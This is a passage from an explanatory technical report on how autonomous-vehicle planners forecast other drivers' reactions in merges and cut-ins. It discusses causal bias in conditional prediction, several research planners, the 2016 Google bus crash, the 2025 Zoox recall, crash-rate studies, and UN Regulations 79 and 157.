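Conditional prediction can also make a planner merge too readily. Suppose recordings contain 100 encounters between a human lane changer and a new follower, and half of the followers are willing to make room. The lane changers can often tell which ones, perhaps because a willing follower eases off early. They merge in front of 38 willing followers and 2 unwilling ones, and wait in the other 60 encounters.

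In 38 of the 40 recorded merges (95%), the follower was willing. A network trained on these recordings will learn that followers make room 95% of the time when the lane changer merges. If an autonomous car has detected no sign of willingness and uses the network to predict what would happen if it merged, the network will still give a 95% chance that the follower makes room, even though only half of all followers are willing.

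The true figure is somewhat higher than 50%, because some unwilling drivers will brake when a car forces its way in. The threshold calculated earlier, for a case in which one refusal in ten ends in a collision, was 90%, so the car would merge if it relied on the network's answer but would probably wait if it used the true figure. The planner needs to know how much a merge causes other drivers to yield, but the recordings mix that influence with the human drivers' choice of whom to merge in front of.

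Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, express the distinction in the notation of causal theory:

observing: P(follower's path | the car merges)

forcing: P(follower's path | do(the car merges))

The "do" means that the car merges regardless of what the follower does. The two probabilities differ when the lane changer in the recordings was responding to the follower.

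In their simulated example, a human driver and an autonomous car are each 15 m from the point where their paths cross. The human is travelling at 8 m/s and the autonomous car at 5 m/s. Each simulated driver gives way if the other car would arrive sooner at its current speed. The autonomous car plans to accelerate at 5 m/s² until it reaches 10 m/s.

In the conditional forecast, the human always yields and the cars never collide. When the autonomous car carries out the plan, the human sometimes doesn't yield, and otherwise brakes much later than forecast. This is because, if the human holds 8 m/s, it takes about 0.75 seconds before the autonomous car is on course to reach the crossing point first. The human is then 9 m from the crossing point and must brake at 3.6 m/s² to stop before it. In the forecast, the human slows down earlier, as if the driver knew the plan in advance.

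Tests on recorded traffic favour the biased forecast. In the example with 100 encounters, a network that predicts yielding with 95% probability has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.20 on the recorded merges. One that correctly gives 50% for a forced merge has a loss of 0.69. Tang and colleagues therefore propose a different check. They divide the car's path into segments and measure how much the later segments improve the forecast for the first moments. The improvement should be close to zero, because a follower can't react to something the car has not yet done. Trajectron++, a well-known conditional predictor, failed this check on recordings of city traffic.

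Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their network can't distinguish correlation from causation, for example when two cars in parallel lanes slow down for the same traffic light. They suggest first checking whether a driver would likely choose the path that the prediction is conditioned on. A forced merge into a closing gap would often fail that check, but that is when a merging car most needs a reliable forecast.

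### Simulating reactions step by step

A predictor can avoid using the autonomous car's future movements by simulating traffic in small time steps. In *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025), every simulated driver chooses the next acceleration and steering angle based on the current traffic situation. The autonomous car follows its plan, and the other drivers can react only to the part of the plan it has already carried out.

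This removes one source of bias but not the other. In the example with 100 encounters, the sign of willingness came before the merge. A step-by-step predictor that misses this sign will still learn that a car crossing the line usually has a willing follower behind it. To correct this, developers would have to give the predictor the signs that human drivers use, or train it on merges that happened regardless of the follower's willingness.

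### From sampled plans to one action

Mustafa and colleagues use a smaller version of SMART, a transformer that generates traffic movements step by step, much as a language model generates text. Their planner is based on model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which tries out many random variations of a plan. Each round has five steps:

1. The planner takes its previous plan and adds random changes to produce many candidate plans.
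2. It groups similar candidates. For one representative of each group, SMART generates several possible reactions by the surrounding vehicles.
3. It estimates the probability of a collision at each future moment. To allow for error, it replaces each forecast position with a bell-shaped spread of positions.
4. It gives each candidate a cost S for leaving the route, driving at the wrong speed and risking a collision. A collision probability above a set threshold adds a further penalty.
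5. It averages the candidates, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−(S − S_min) ÷ β), where S_min is the lowest cost and β determines how strongly the planner favours cheap plans.

In the third step, the planner combines the risks from different vehicles as if they were independent. If the probability of hitting the new follower is 10% and that of hitting the new leader is 2%, the total collision probability is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98 = 11.8%.

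Three invented candidates illustrate the weighting in the last step. Inching forward at 0.5 m/s² has a cost of 2, waiting at 0 m/s² has a cost of 3, and merging immediately at 2 m/s² has a cost of 7. If β is 1, their weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the average acceleration is 0.37 m/s². The car applies only this first action, then observes the traffic and repeats the calculation.

The method seems to underestimate unlikely reactions. SMART already generates likely reactions more often, but the published formulas then weight each reaction by its probability, so the probability is counted twice. Suppose the other driver has an 80% chance of yielding and a 20% chance of refusing. Ten samples would contain about eight yields and two refusals. Weighting them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives totals of 6.4 and 0.4, so the estimated chance of refusal falls from 20% to about 6%, which makes merging look safer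 than it is.

### Inching forward to find out

While the car stays in the middle of its lane, willing and unwilling followers behave much the same. Suppose a willing follower holds its speed with probability 0.90 and an unwilling one with probability 0.95. If the car initially assigns a probability of 0.50 to the follower being willing, observing it hold its speed lowers that probability only to 0.49.

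Once the car moves up to the line, the follower has a reason to respond, so its behaviour reveals more. In the earlier belief-update example, seeing the follower brake once raised the belief from 0.50 to 0.86. Choosing an action partly for the information it will produce is called active probing.

In Mustafa's planner, probing emerges from the collision risk, without an estimate of cooperation level or a reward for gaining information. When a plan leaves the follower's response unclear, the forecast positions cover a larger area and the estimated risk is usually higher. Moving the car assertively towards the target lane tends to make SMART's forecasts more similar, which lowers the estimated risk. In the group's examples, the forecasts converged on yielding or refusing much sooner when SMART took the car's plan into account.

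However, forecasts can agree with each other and still be wrong. If SMART has learned from recorded merges that followers nearly always make room, an assertive plan will look safe for that reason alone. A probe can also provoke resistance. Isele's simulated drivers have one threshold for reacting to the merging car and another for yielding to it. Between the two, they move forward to block the gap.

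### Two simulated merges

The group tested the planner in nuPlan, a driving simulator, among simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. These drivers followed MR-IDM, a variant of the intelligent driver model. In one test, the autonomous car had to move into an occupied adjacent lane. In the other, it had to join from a slip road as another vehicle approached. Average speeds were only 1.5 to 3.6 m/s.

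All four competing planners also used SMART and MPPI, so the comparison isolates the way in which each planner used the forecasts.

| Planner | Adjacent lane: merge rate | Adjacent lane: time to merge | Slip road: collisions | Slip road: time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75% | 11.8 s | 0% | 8.3 s |
| Forecast ignores the car's plan | 37.5% | 13.0 s | 10% | 11.5 s |
| Forecast based only on the previous plan | 56.25% | 12.5 s | 25% | 7.8 s |
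| Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 62.5% | 12.5 s | 20% | 7.5 s |
| Several reactions, with fixed probabilities | 56.25% | 12.3 s | 15% | 9.1 s |

The planner that did not account for its own influence on other drivers showed signs of the frozen robot problem. It merged least often in the adjacent-lane test and took longest in both tests. The other three competitors merged more often but collided in 15% to 25% of the slip-road runs, because they overestimated cooperation. For example, one planned only for the most likely reaction, so it did not account for a possible refusal whenever yielding was more likely.

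Conditional prediction alone therefore didn't make merging safe, even with a step-by-step predictor. The full method and the planner with fixed probabilities both considered several reactions to each plan. The full method also updated the probabilities of those reactions over the forecast period, which makes probing worthwhile, but the two differed by only three collisions on the slip road.

Mustafa and colleagues report 20 runs per scenario, which is too few to establish how safe the method is. Even with no collisions in 20 runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

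The merge rates also don't fit 20 runs, since 37.5% of 20 is 7.5. All five rates fit 16 runs, with 12, 6, 9, 10 and 9 merges. If there were 16 runs, the full method merged in only two more of them than its closest competitor. Even a difference as large as 12 merges against 6 would occur by chance about 7% of the time between two equally good planners.

The results were similar in a third test, a left turn across oncoming traffic. The full method had no collisions and one deadlock in 20 runs, while the other methods had one or two collisions and two to six deadlocks. The three tests are encouraging, but all the other drivers followed variants of one formula, so the tests don't show how a human driver would respond to a car that inches towards the lane.

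### Plans that branch

Contingency planning prepares for different reactions. Suppose a follower has a 50% chance of yielding, and waiting for the next gap takes 10 seconds. A planner that must commit to one path can either risk a collision or wait. A contingency planner can spend 1 second edging towards the line, then merge if the follower slows and drop back if it doesn't. If the follower's reaction is always clear by then, this plan avoids a collision and has an average delay of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 seconds.

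In *Contingencies from Observations* (2021), Rhinehart, He and colleagues built such a planner from a learned model of driver behaviour. They tested it in the CARLA simulator on left turns, overtaking, and right turns into an occupied lane. In each case, the other driver might or might not yield. The table gives the number of runs, out of 30, in which the car was as quick as an expert and had no near-collision.

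| Planner | Left turn | Overtaking | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed path, ignoring the car's influence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed path, assuming others follow the car's plan for them | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Contingency planner | 28 | 27 | 27 |

The planner that ignored its influence on the other driver reached the goal in all 90 runs but always waited for the other car. The planner that planned as if the other driver would cooperate was fast, but had a near-collision whenever the driver refused. In 2016, a Google test car collided with a bus after similarly predicting that the bus would yield.

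Rhinehart and colleagues gave the contingency planner an advantage by training it on scripted encounters with the same decision points as the tests. The results show that it could act on a clear reaction once it had seen one, but human reactions may be less clear.

A branching plan is safe only if the car can still carry out the alternative. Isele's planner therefore rejects any action that could lead to a collision under any of the other driver's predicted responses. The car may edge towards a gap only while it can still slow down and return to its lane. Isele warns that a response the planner failed to predict can still be dangerous.

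### More caution when the driver is hard to read

A planner can also adjust its safety margin to its uncertainty about the other driver. In November 2026, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu, in *When to Probe and When to Act*, introduced a planner that summarises this uncertainty in a number called clarity:

clarity = 1 ÷ (1 + V).

V is the variance of the planner's estimate of the driver's aggressiveness. If V is 1, clarity is 0.5, and if observations reduce V to 0.25, clarity rises to 0.8. The planner requires a safety margin of

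basic margin + κ × V,

where κ sets how much extra room uncertainty requires. With an invented basic margin of 1 m and a κ of 2 m, the required margin falls from 3 m to 1.5 m as clarity rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The planner compares this requirement with the average margin in the worst 5% of forecast outcomes. It also pays a cost for low clarity, which encourages it to probe early and fades as the driver becomes easier to read.

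In 500 simulated lane merges, the planner succeeded in 94.6% and collided in 1.2% (six runs). The best of four competitors, which also learned about the other driver during the merge, succeeded in 92.6% and collided in 1.4% (seven runs). It was also half a second faster on average.

A second set of simulations, which also included intersections, compared versions of the planner. The full version, which adjusted its safety margin according to clarity, succeeded in 92.9% of runs, collided in 0.9% and took 5.6 seconds on average. With a margin that did not depend on clarity, collisions fell to 0.5%, but success fell to 86.7% and the average time rose to 7.9 seconds. A version that ignored uncertainty was fastest, at 5.0 seconds, but collided in 5.6% of runs.

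Clarity measures how precise the estimate is, not whether it is correct. Wang and colleagues assume that the variance reflects the true error and that the driver's character stays the same during the encounter. The planner could already have reduced its margin by the time a driver who seemed cooperative suddenly closed the gap. The simulations also contained only two vehicles, so the planner never had to assess a new follower and a new leader at the same time.

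### Why low error on recordings is not enough

A planner has to compare several possible decisions, but a recording shows only what happened after one of them. Suppose the lane changer waited in 95 of 100 recorded encounters and the followers then held their speed. A predictor that always forecasts a steady speed will be accurate in those 95 cases, but it can't show what the followers would have done if the lane changer had merged.

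A car's own errors also accumulate once it is driving. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared a new planner with a network that imitates recorded driving. On recordings from Waymo cars, the imitator's planned position after 5 seconds was 0.25 m from the true one, and the new planner's was 1.20 m away. But when each system drove 100 simulated scenarios, the imitator completed 60% without a collision or leaving its route, and the new planner completed 96%. After 5 seconds of driving, the imitator was 23 m from the recorded position and the new planner was 2.2 m away.

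The comparison with recordings always starts from a position that a human driver reached. In the driving test, each error moves the car slightly away from its recorded position, and the next decision starts from there, so the imitator may soon end up in situations unlike any in its training data. It also planned average accelerations of 9 m/s², about the limit of a car's brakes, a problem that position error does not reveal.

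*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares several planners' position error on recordings with their driving score in simulation. Lower errors went with better driving, but the correlation of −0.36 was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). UniAD had a lower position error than Hydra-NeXt (0.73 against 0.92) but a much worse driving score (38 against 66). But another score calculated from recordings, which also rates safety and progress, had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight planners. Recorded traffic can therefore be useful for testing if researchers measure more than position.

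Forecasts of other vehicles have the same problem. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained simulated drivers in two ways and found similar position errors after 10 seconds, 14.4 and 13.6 m. But 10.6% of the drivers trained by direct imitation collided, compared with 0.65% of those that also practised in simulation. A planner that used the imitation-trained drivers to forecast reactions would predict many collisions that real drivers would avoid.

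Even a closed-loop test may leave out the reactions that matter in a merge. In the simulator Meng and colleagues used, the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths, so a new follower could not respond to the autonomous car. Mustafa's simulated followers can brake for the merging car, which makes that test more relevant to merging, but how often they brake depends on the cooperation settings the researchers chose.

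## Two crashes after wrong forecasts: Google in 2016 and Zoox in 2025

Two companies have described crashes on public roads that followed a wrong forecast of another driver, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened. In Mountain View, California, in 2016, a Google test car predicted that a bus would yield, but the bus kept going. In Las Vegas in 2025, a robotaxi built by Zoox, an Amazon subsidiary, predicted that another car would pull out, but that car stopped.

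Both crashes resembled lane-change conflicts, though neither involved an ordinary motorway lane change. The Google car was moving sideways within one wide lane of a city street, so it was like a car changing lanes, with the bus as its new follower. The Zoox robotaxi was driving along a road and tracking a car at a driveway, much as it would track a car that might cut in.

### The bus on El Camino Real

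Some right-hand lanes on El Camino Real, a main road through Mountain View, are wide enough for two lines of traffic. A car that waits in the middle of such a lane to turn right holds up everyone behind it. Google had therefore begun, a few weeks before the crash, to make its cars keep to the right-hand edge before a turn, according to its monthly report, now available as Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016). (The Google project later became Waymo.)

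On the afternoon of 14 February 2016, a Lexus SUV with a test driver behind the wheel stopped because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. Google's accident report to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, quoted by Live Science, describes what happened next. When the light turned green, a few cars went past, and the Lexus began to move back towards the centre of the lane. The test driver saw a bus coming up in the left mirror but believed it would stop or slow down. About three seconds later, the Lexus touched the side of the bus while moving at less than 2 mph (0.9 m/s), with the bus moving at about 15 mph (6.7 m/s).

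The bus was carrying 15 passengers. No one was injured, and the police did not come to the scene, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Self-Driving Car In Fender-Bender With VTA Bus*.

The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the Lexus was ahead of it. A lead gave drivers priority in the Delft simulator, where speeds were nearly equal, but the bus was more than seven times as fast as the Lexus. Google imagined that the bus driver assumed the Lexus would stay where it was. The driver had little reason to think otherwise, because the Lexus was moving sideways at only 0.3 m/s if it was angled 20° to the lane.

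The gap was also short. According to an Associated Press account published by KQED, footage from the front of the bus shows little more than a car length between the bus and the vehicle ahead. At 15 mph, a 6 m gap passes a car at the kerb in less than a second, so the Lexus could have used it only if the bus had dropped back. MOBIL's safety criterion, a simple limit on the follower's braking, would have kept the Lexus at the kerb, because with the "normal" values used earlier it requires a lag gap of about 12 m at these speeds, on top of the car's own length.

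Still, a bus driver who noticed the Lexus and wanted to let it in could probably have done so. The bus covered about 20 m in the last three seconds. Stopping within 20 m from that speed takes braking of 1.1 m/s², or 2.2 m/s² if the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the front of the bus had already passed the Lexus's front wing when they touched.

### Waiting for the bus to slow down

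Driving more slowly would hardly have helped, because the Lexus was already moving at less than walking pace. But a car at 0.9 m/s that takes 0.2 seconds to respond and then brakes at 3 m/s² stops within about 0.3 m, so the Lexus could have edged out, stopped short of the bus's path and gone on only once the bus was clearly slowing. If the bus had not slowed, the wait would have been short, because at 15 mph an articulated bus about 18 m long, like this one, takes between 3 and 4 seconds to pass a car.

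To stop in time, the planner would have needed to consider that the bus might not yield, and to compare both possibilities with the bus's actual motion. In the earlier belief-update example, a cooperative driver holds speed with a probability of 0.4 and an uncooperative one with a probability of 0.9. If the planner had started with a 90% probability that the bus would yield, and the bus had held its speed at each one-second check, that probability would have fallen to 80% after one second, 64% after two and 44% after three. There would have been good reason to stop after the first second. This assumes that the bus held its speed, since the accident report gives its speed only at the moment of the crash.

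The test driver was there to catch such errors but did not intervene, because the driver had made the same forecast as the software. A human supervisor is a weak safeguard against mistakes that the supervisor is just as likely to make.

Google reviewed the crash and thousands of variations on it in its simulator, then changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This probably improves the initial forecast, but it would not help with a car or van that doesn't yield unless the planner detects in time that the vehicle isn't slowing. Google did not say whether it had also changed how the planner detects this. It accepted "some responsibility", saying there would have been no collision if its car had not moved.

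### The car at the driveway in Las Vegas

The Zoox crash happened on 8 April 2025, with nobody on board the robotaxi and no injuries. According to the company's account, quoted by James (2025) in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, a passenger car was approaching the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue, so it slowed down and steered to the right, but the car stopped in the shoulder lane and yielded completely. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car, causing minor damage to both vehicles.

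Steering right makes sense if the other car was coming from the right and the software predicted that it would cross, because the robotaxi would then have passed behind it. When the other car stopped, the robotaxi's path led towards it.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), a mandatory filing with the US road safety regulator, describes the fault in general terms. When the robotaxi is travelling above 40 mph and another vehicle creeps out of a driveway towards its lane and then stops, the software "may make an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle will enter the lane. The robotaxi may then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to respond in time.

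The two accounts differ on the other car's speed. The company's public statement describes it as "quickly approaching" the lane, while the recall report covers vehicles that encroach gradually. NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), the regulator's letter acknowledging the recall, also describes a slow approach. High confidence in the forecast would be understandable if the car came out of the driveway fast, because it would be likely to continue. If it crept forward, the driver may have been about to go or only trying to see past an obstacle.

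### What "inaccurately confident" means

Even a calibrated forecast can be wrong. When a calibrated predictor gives a 95% probability that a car will continue, about one such car in twenty will still stop. A predictor is overconfident if far more of them stop. A developer can't tell from one crash whether its predictor was overconfident, so it has to examine many similar encounters. Zoox used simulation and further analysis to find the cause, but its recall report contains no probabilities.

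Even a calibrated 95% probability that the other car would keep moving would not have justified the robotaxi's manoeuvre if a safer one was available. Suppose that steering right causes a collision whenever the other car stops, and that braking early in the lane is safe either way. If a collision is again 100 times as bad as a delay, the threshold for steering right is 99%, the same as for merging in front of a follower. A planner that accounted for the chance of a stop would have braked in its lane at 95%, whereas one that considered only the likeliest outcome would steer right at 60% as well as at 99%.

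So the predictor could be at fault for giving too high a probability to its forecast, or the planner could be at fault for not allowing for the alternative. The recall report gives the prediction as the cause, but it also describes a plan that depended on that prediction.

### Why 40 mph mattered

According to the recall report, Zoox confirmed that the problem occurs only above 40 mph (18 m/s). The report does not specify whether the software made the wrong forecast only at those speeds, or also made it at lower speeds but could still correct it. The second explanation is plausible because a car needs less distance to brake at lower speeds.

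Suppose the robotaxi is 60 m from the place where the other car will stop. The table shows how hard it must brake to stop before that point.

| Braking begins | At 30 mph | At 45 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.5 m/s² | 3.4 m/s² |
| After 1 second | 1.9 m/s² | 5.1 m/s² |
| After 2 seconds | 2.7 m/s² | 10.2 m/s² |

At 30 mph, the car can act on the wrong forecast for two seconds and still stop in time without braking hard, but at 45 mph, stopping after the same delay would take more than the roughly 9 m/s² of deceleration that a car's brakes can provide. The 40 mph limit comes from Zoox's analysis, and the distance is invented. The example shows how a modest increase in speed can make an otherwise harmless forecasting error cause a crash.

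A lower speed would therefore probably have prevented this collision, unlike the one in Mountain View. It is harder to judge whether deciding to steer later would have prevented it. If the other car stayed in the shoulder lane, as Zoox stated, the robotaxi might have passed it safely by staying in its own lane. But if the car had pulled out and the robotaxi had done nothing, the robotaxi would have hit it at full speed. To postpone the decision to steer, the robotaxi would have had to slow down early, so that it could still stop whatever the other driver did.

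### The recall and the remedy

Zoox stopped all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it resumed service where speeds stay below 40 mph, but kept off faster routes in Las Vegas. By 11 April it had identified the cause and begun testing new software. By 17 April it had installed the update on every affected vehicle on public roads, and it filed the recall afterward.

The recall covers all 270 vehicles that could have been running the faulty software between August 2024 and April 2025. They include test vehicles with drivers as well as robotaxis. Zoox reports a single crash. The company owns the whole fleet, so no customers had to bring in cars for repair.

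The recall report does not say what the update changed. Zoox may have lowered the predictor's confidence, made the predictor better at recognising a car that is about to stop, or made the planner allow for both outcomes. Only the last change would also protect against a different wrong forecast.

### Opposite errors and no safe bias

Google's software predicted too much cooperation from the other driver, while Zoox's predicted too little. Google's error resembles the optimistic bias that conditional prediction models can learn from recorded merges, although Google did not explain how it had trained its predictor.

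Assuming that other drivers won't yield is safe only if the car responds by waiting. If it swerves or brakes hard instead, that reaction can itself cause a crash. In the bus crash, the assumption would have kept the Lexus at the kerb, but it led the Zoox robotaxi to steer right.

An earlier problem at Zoox shows the danger of unnecessary braking. Shepardson (2025) reports that two motorcyclists were injured in 2024 when they hit the back of Zoox vehicles that had braked unexpectedly. In one case, according to Zoox, the rider came up quickly from behind and crossed from the left to the right of the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked too hard. Zoox recalled its vehicles to update the software for this fault too.

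It is safer to choose an action that remains acceptable under both forecasts, as Isele's planner does. For the Lexus, that would have meant moving slowly and stopping short of the bus. For the robotaxi, it would probably have meant braking early and moderately in its own lane, if the vehicles behind had time to respond.

### How common are such crashes?

By Google's count, its prototypes drove about 400,000 miles on city streets between September 2014 and November 2015 without causing a collision. The Associated Press estimated that they had driven another 100,000 miles by the time of the bus crash. One crash in about 500,000 miles is too little data to estimate a useful crash rate.

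*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined crashes of highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies must report these crashes to the federal government, and during that period they had to report even trivial contact. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported. To make the two comparable, the researchers read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or might have met that test.

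Only Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven, so the group could calculate rates for Waymo alone. Its driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. The group compared them with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways for both.

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
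|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower (60% to 75% lower) |
| Sideswipe | 9 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 77% lower (55% to 88% lower) |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 61% lower (41% to 74% lower) |
| Waymo car struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 40% lower (65% lower to 3% higher) |
| Waymo car struck the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 91% lower (63% to 98% lower) |

The bus crash most closely matches a sideswipe, and a collision with a car leaving a driveway would usually count as a side impact or an angle crash. Waymo's rates were clearly lower for both groups.

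The study also gives a rough idea of how often the automated vehicle was to blame. Across all companies, including supervised test drives, there were 15 reportable sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction. The researchers judged that the automated vehicle was, or might have been, the main contributor in only one of these, and in 6 of the 45 side impacts and angle crashes. Crashes like the one in Mountain View therefore seem to be rare, at least among those serious enough to report. But the companies wrote the crash descriptions, and nearly all the descriptions had some information blacked out.

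### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a comparison that covers more driving, 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company counts its crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault, and calculates how many such crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo had 12 lateral crashes between vehicles, the group closest to lane changes, where human drivers would have had 68, a reduction of 82%. At intersections it had 15 crashes instead of 404. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169.

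The method follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which sorted crashes into eleven types and matched the human figures to the same kinds of vehicle, road and place. Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human figures to correct for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that correction, the human total for lateral crashes would be about 46 and the reduction would be 74%, so the correction doesn't account for the result.

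Waymo has a stake in these figures, but the IIHS researchers reached similar conclusions using a different method. Both comparisons rely on Waymo's mileage and on crash reports that Waymo filed, so they are not fully independent.

### What crash rates leave out

A low crash rate does not show that a car forecasts other drivers well. Neither comparison counts how many lane changes or merges the cars attempted. A car that waits for very long gaps, or takes a route that avoids a difficult merge, will have few lateral crashes even if it forecasts poorly whether other drivers will yield. The rates also exclude wrong forecasts that did not lead to a crash because the car braked in time or the other driver made room.

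Crashes of the same type can also have different causes. In a sideswipe, the Waymo car may have misjudged a following car, or another driver may have moved into a Waymo car that was keeping its lane. A rear-end crash may happen because the Waymo car stopped for a cut-in that never came, or because the driver behind was looking at a phone. The smaller reduction in crashes where a Waymo car was struck from behind is consistent with some unexpected braking, but also with a car having little control over the driver behind it. The Waymo car was stationary before 28 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study.

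Filtering out minor crashes makes the comparison with humans fairer, but it removes much of the evidence about merging. Of the 134 same-direction sideswipes in the IIHS sample, 119 were excluded as too minor. A 2 mph contact with no injuries and no police involvement might well have been excluded too, though both crashes described here fall outside the study period anyway. Zoox does not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate.

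The figures are even less useful for judging merges at freeway speeds. The human rates in both comparisons exclude freeways. *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* (Lee, 2025) reported that Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area only in November 2025. The freeway recall that Waymo filed in November 2026 was for cars that entered closed lanes and kept driving, not for problems with merging, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

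## Legal tests for cut-ins and lane changes: UN Regulations 79 and 157

In many countries, manufacturers must pass legal tests before they can sell a car. UN Regulations 79 and 157 set numerical requirements for lane changes and cut-ins. The United States does not use this approval system, so neither regulation applied to the Google or Zoox vehicles.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h while a human stays ready to take over. Some can also change lanes by themselves. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018) covers steering assistance, including lane changes that the driver starts with the indicator while holding the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists two later supplements to Regulation 157, which deal with data records and procedure and do not change the figures used here.

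### When another vehicle cuts in

In a cut-in, the automated car becomes the follower. Regulation 157 forbids it from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) points out that this wording allows for some remaining risk.

For cut-ins, the regulation defines part of that duty with a formula. The car must avoid a collision if the other vehicle holds a steady, lower speed, has been visibly moving sideways for at least 0.72 seconds, and leaves a time to collision (TTC) of

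TTC > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s,

where v is the speed difference. The TTC counts from the moment the other vehicle's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking. Multiplying both sides by v turns the condition into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v. This is how far the car closes in if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² until the speeds match.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 33 m/s in the left-hand lane and a car travelling at 25 m/s pulls out in front of it. The speed difference is 8 m/s, so the threshold is 8 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.02 seconds, which is a gap of 8.1 m at that closing speed. The automated car must avoid the collision if the other car is 10 m ahead when its tyre reaches the 0.3 m point, but the formula does not apply if the other car is only 7 m ahead.

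A car can pass this test without predicting the other driver's intention, because the other vehicle is already in the car's lane when timing starts. The regulation also requires "anticipatory behaviour" towards vehicles that cut in, but sets no numerical threshold for it. The car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in situations the formula doesn't cover, such as when a vehicle cuts in and then brakes.

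### The competent driver

Regulation 157 offers two models of that driver as guidance. An approval authority can simulate a cut-in with either one. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the cut-in counts as preventable.

The first driver ignores sideways movement until the other vehicle's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane, since vehicles often wander that far. The driver then reacts in stages, which the table applies to the same cut-in at a closing speed of 8 m/s.

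| Stage | Duration | Distance lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 6.0 m |
| Braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking until speeds match | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |

This driver therefore needs 15.7 m when the other vehicle passes the 0.375 m limit. If that vehicle takes another 0.9 seconds to reach the point where the TTC formula applies, 8.5 m remain by then. The two tests give almost the same result in this case.

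They can differ at higher closing speeds, because the driver considers a cut-in dangerous only when the TTC is below 2 seconds. At 130 km/h behind a vehicle doing 70 km/h, a TTC of 2 seconds corresponds to a gap of 33 m. If the driver's 0.75-second delay begins only then, even the hardest braking in the model (0.85 g) needs about 34 m.

### The fuzzy safety model

The second driver anticipates danger and brakes in proportion to it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre developed this model, called the fuzzy safety model. The centre's paper *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* examines how such models separate preventable from unpreventable scenarios on motorways.

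The model first checks for a sideways conflict. The other vehicle must be fully ahead, slower, moving towards the car's lane and on course to reach it before the car has passed. If any of these conditions isn't met, the simulated driver doesn't brake, according to *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The model therefore doesn't cover a vehicle that moves over while still alongside.

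Next, the model compares the distance ahead with two limits. If u is the car's speed and w the other vehicle's speed, they are

safe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 4) − w²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75u + u²/(2 × 6) − w²/(2 × 7).

The figures represent a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², maximum braking of 6 m/s², and the other vehicle's emergency braking of 7 m/s². The extra 2 m is the space left when both vehicles have stopped. A "proactive" score rises from 0 to 1 as the distance minus another 2 m falls from the safe limit to the unsafe limit. The driver brakes at 4 m/s² multiplied by that score.

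In the example, the limits are 118 m and 71 m. If the other car pulls out 100 m ahead, the score is 0.43 and the driver brakes at 1.7 m/s². At 40 m, the score is 1 and the driver brakes at 4 m/s², although less than 1 m/s² would be enough to match speeds. The braking is this strong because the model allows for the other car braking hard after moving over.

A second, "critical" score assumes that the other vehicle holds its speed. When the car's own speed is steady, this score starts to rise once the distance falls below 14 m and reaches 1 at 11.3 m. As the score rises, the braking increases from 4 to 6 m/s². "Fuzzy" refers to these gradual scores between safe and unsafe.

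Researchers replayed 38 real cut-in near-crashes with each model in place of the human driver. One model generally braked later than the humans and crashed in three cases. The other braked much earlier and may have been oversensitive to small sideways movements. This behavior fits the fuzzy model, which makes no allowance for wandering within the lane.

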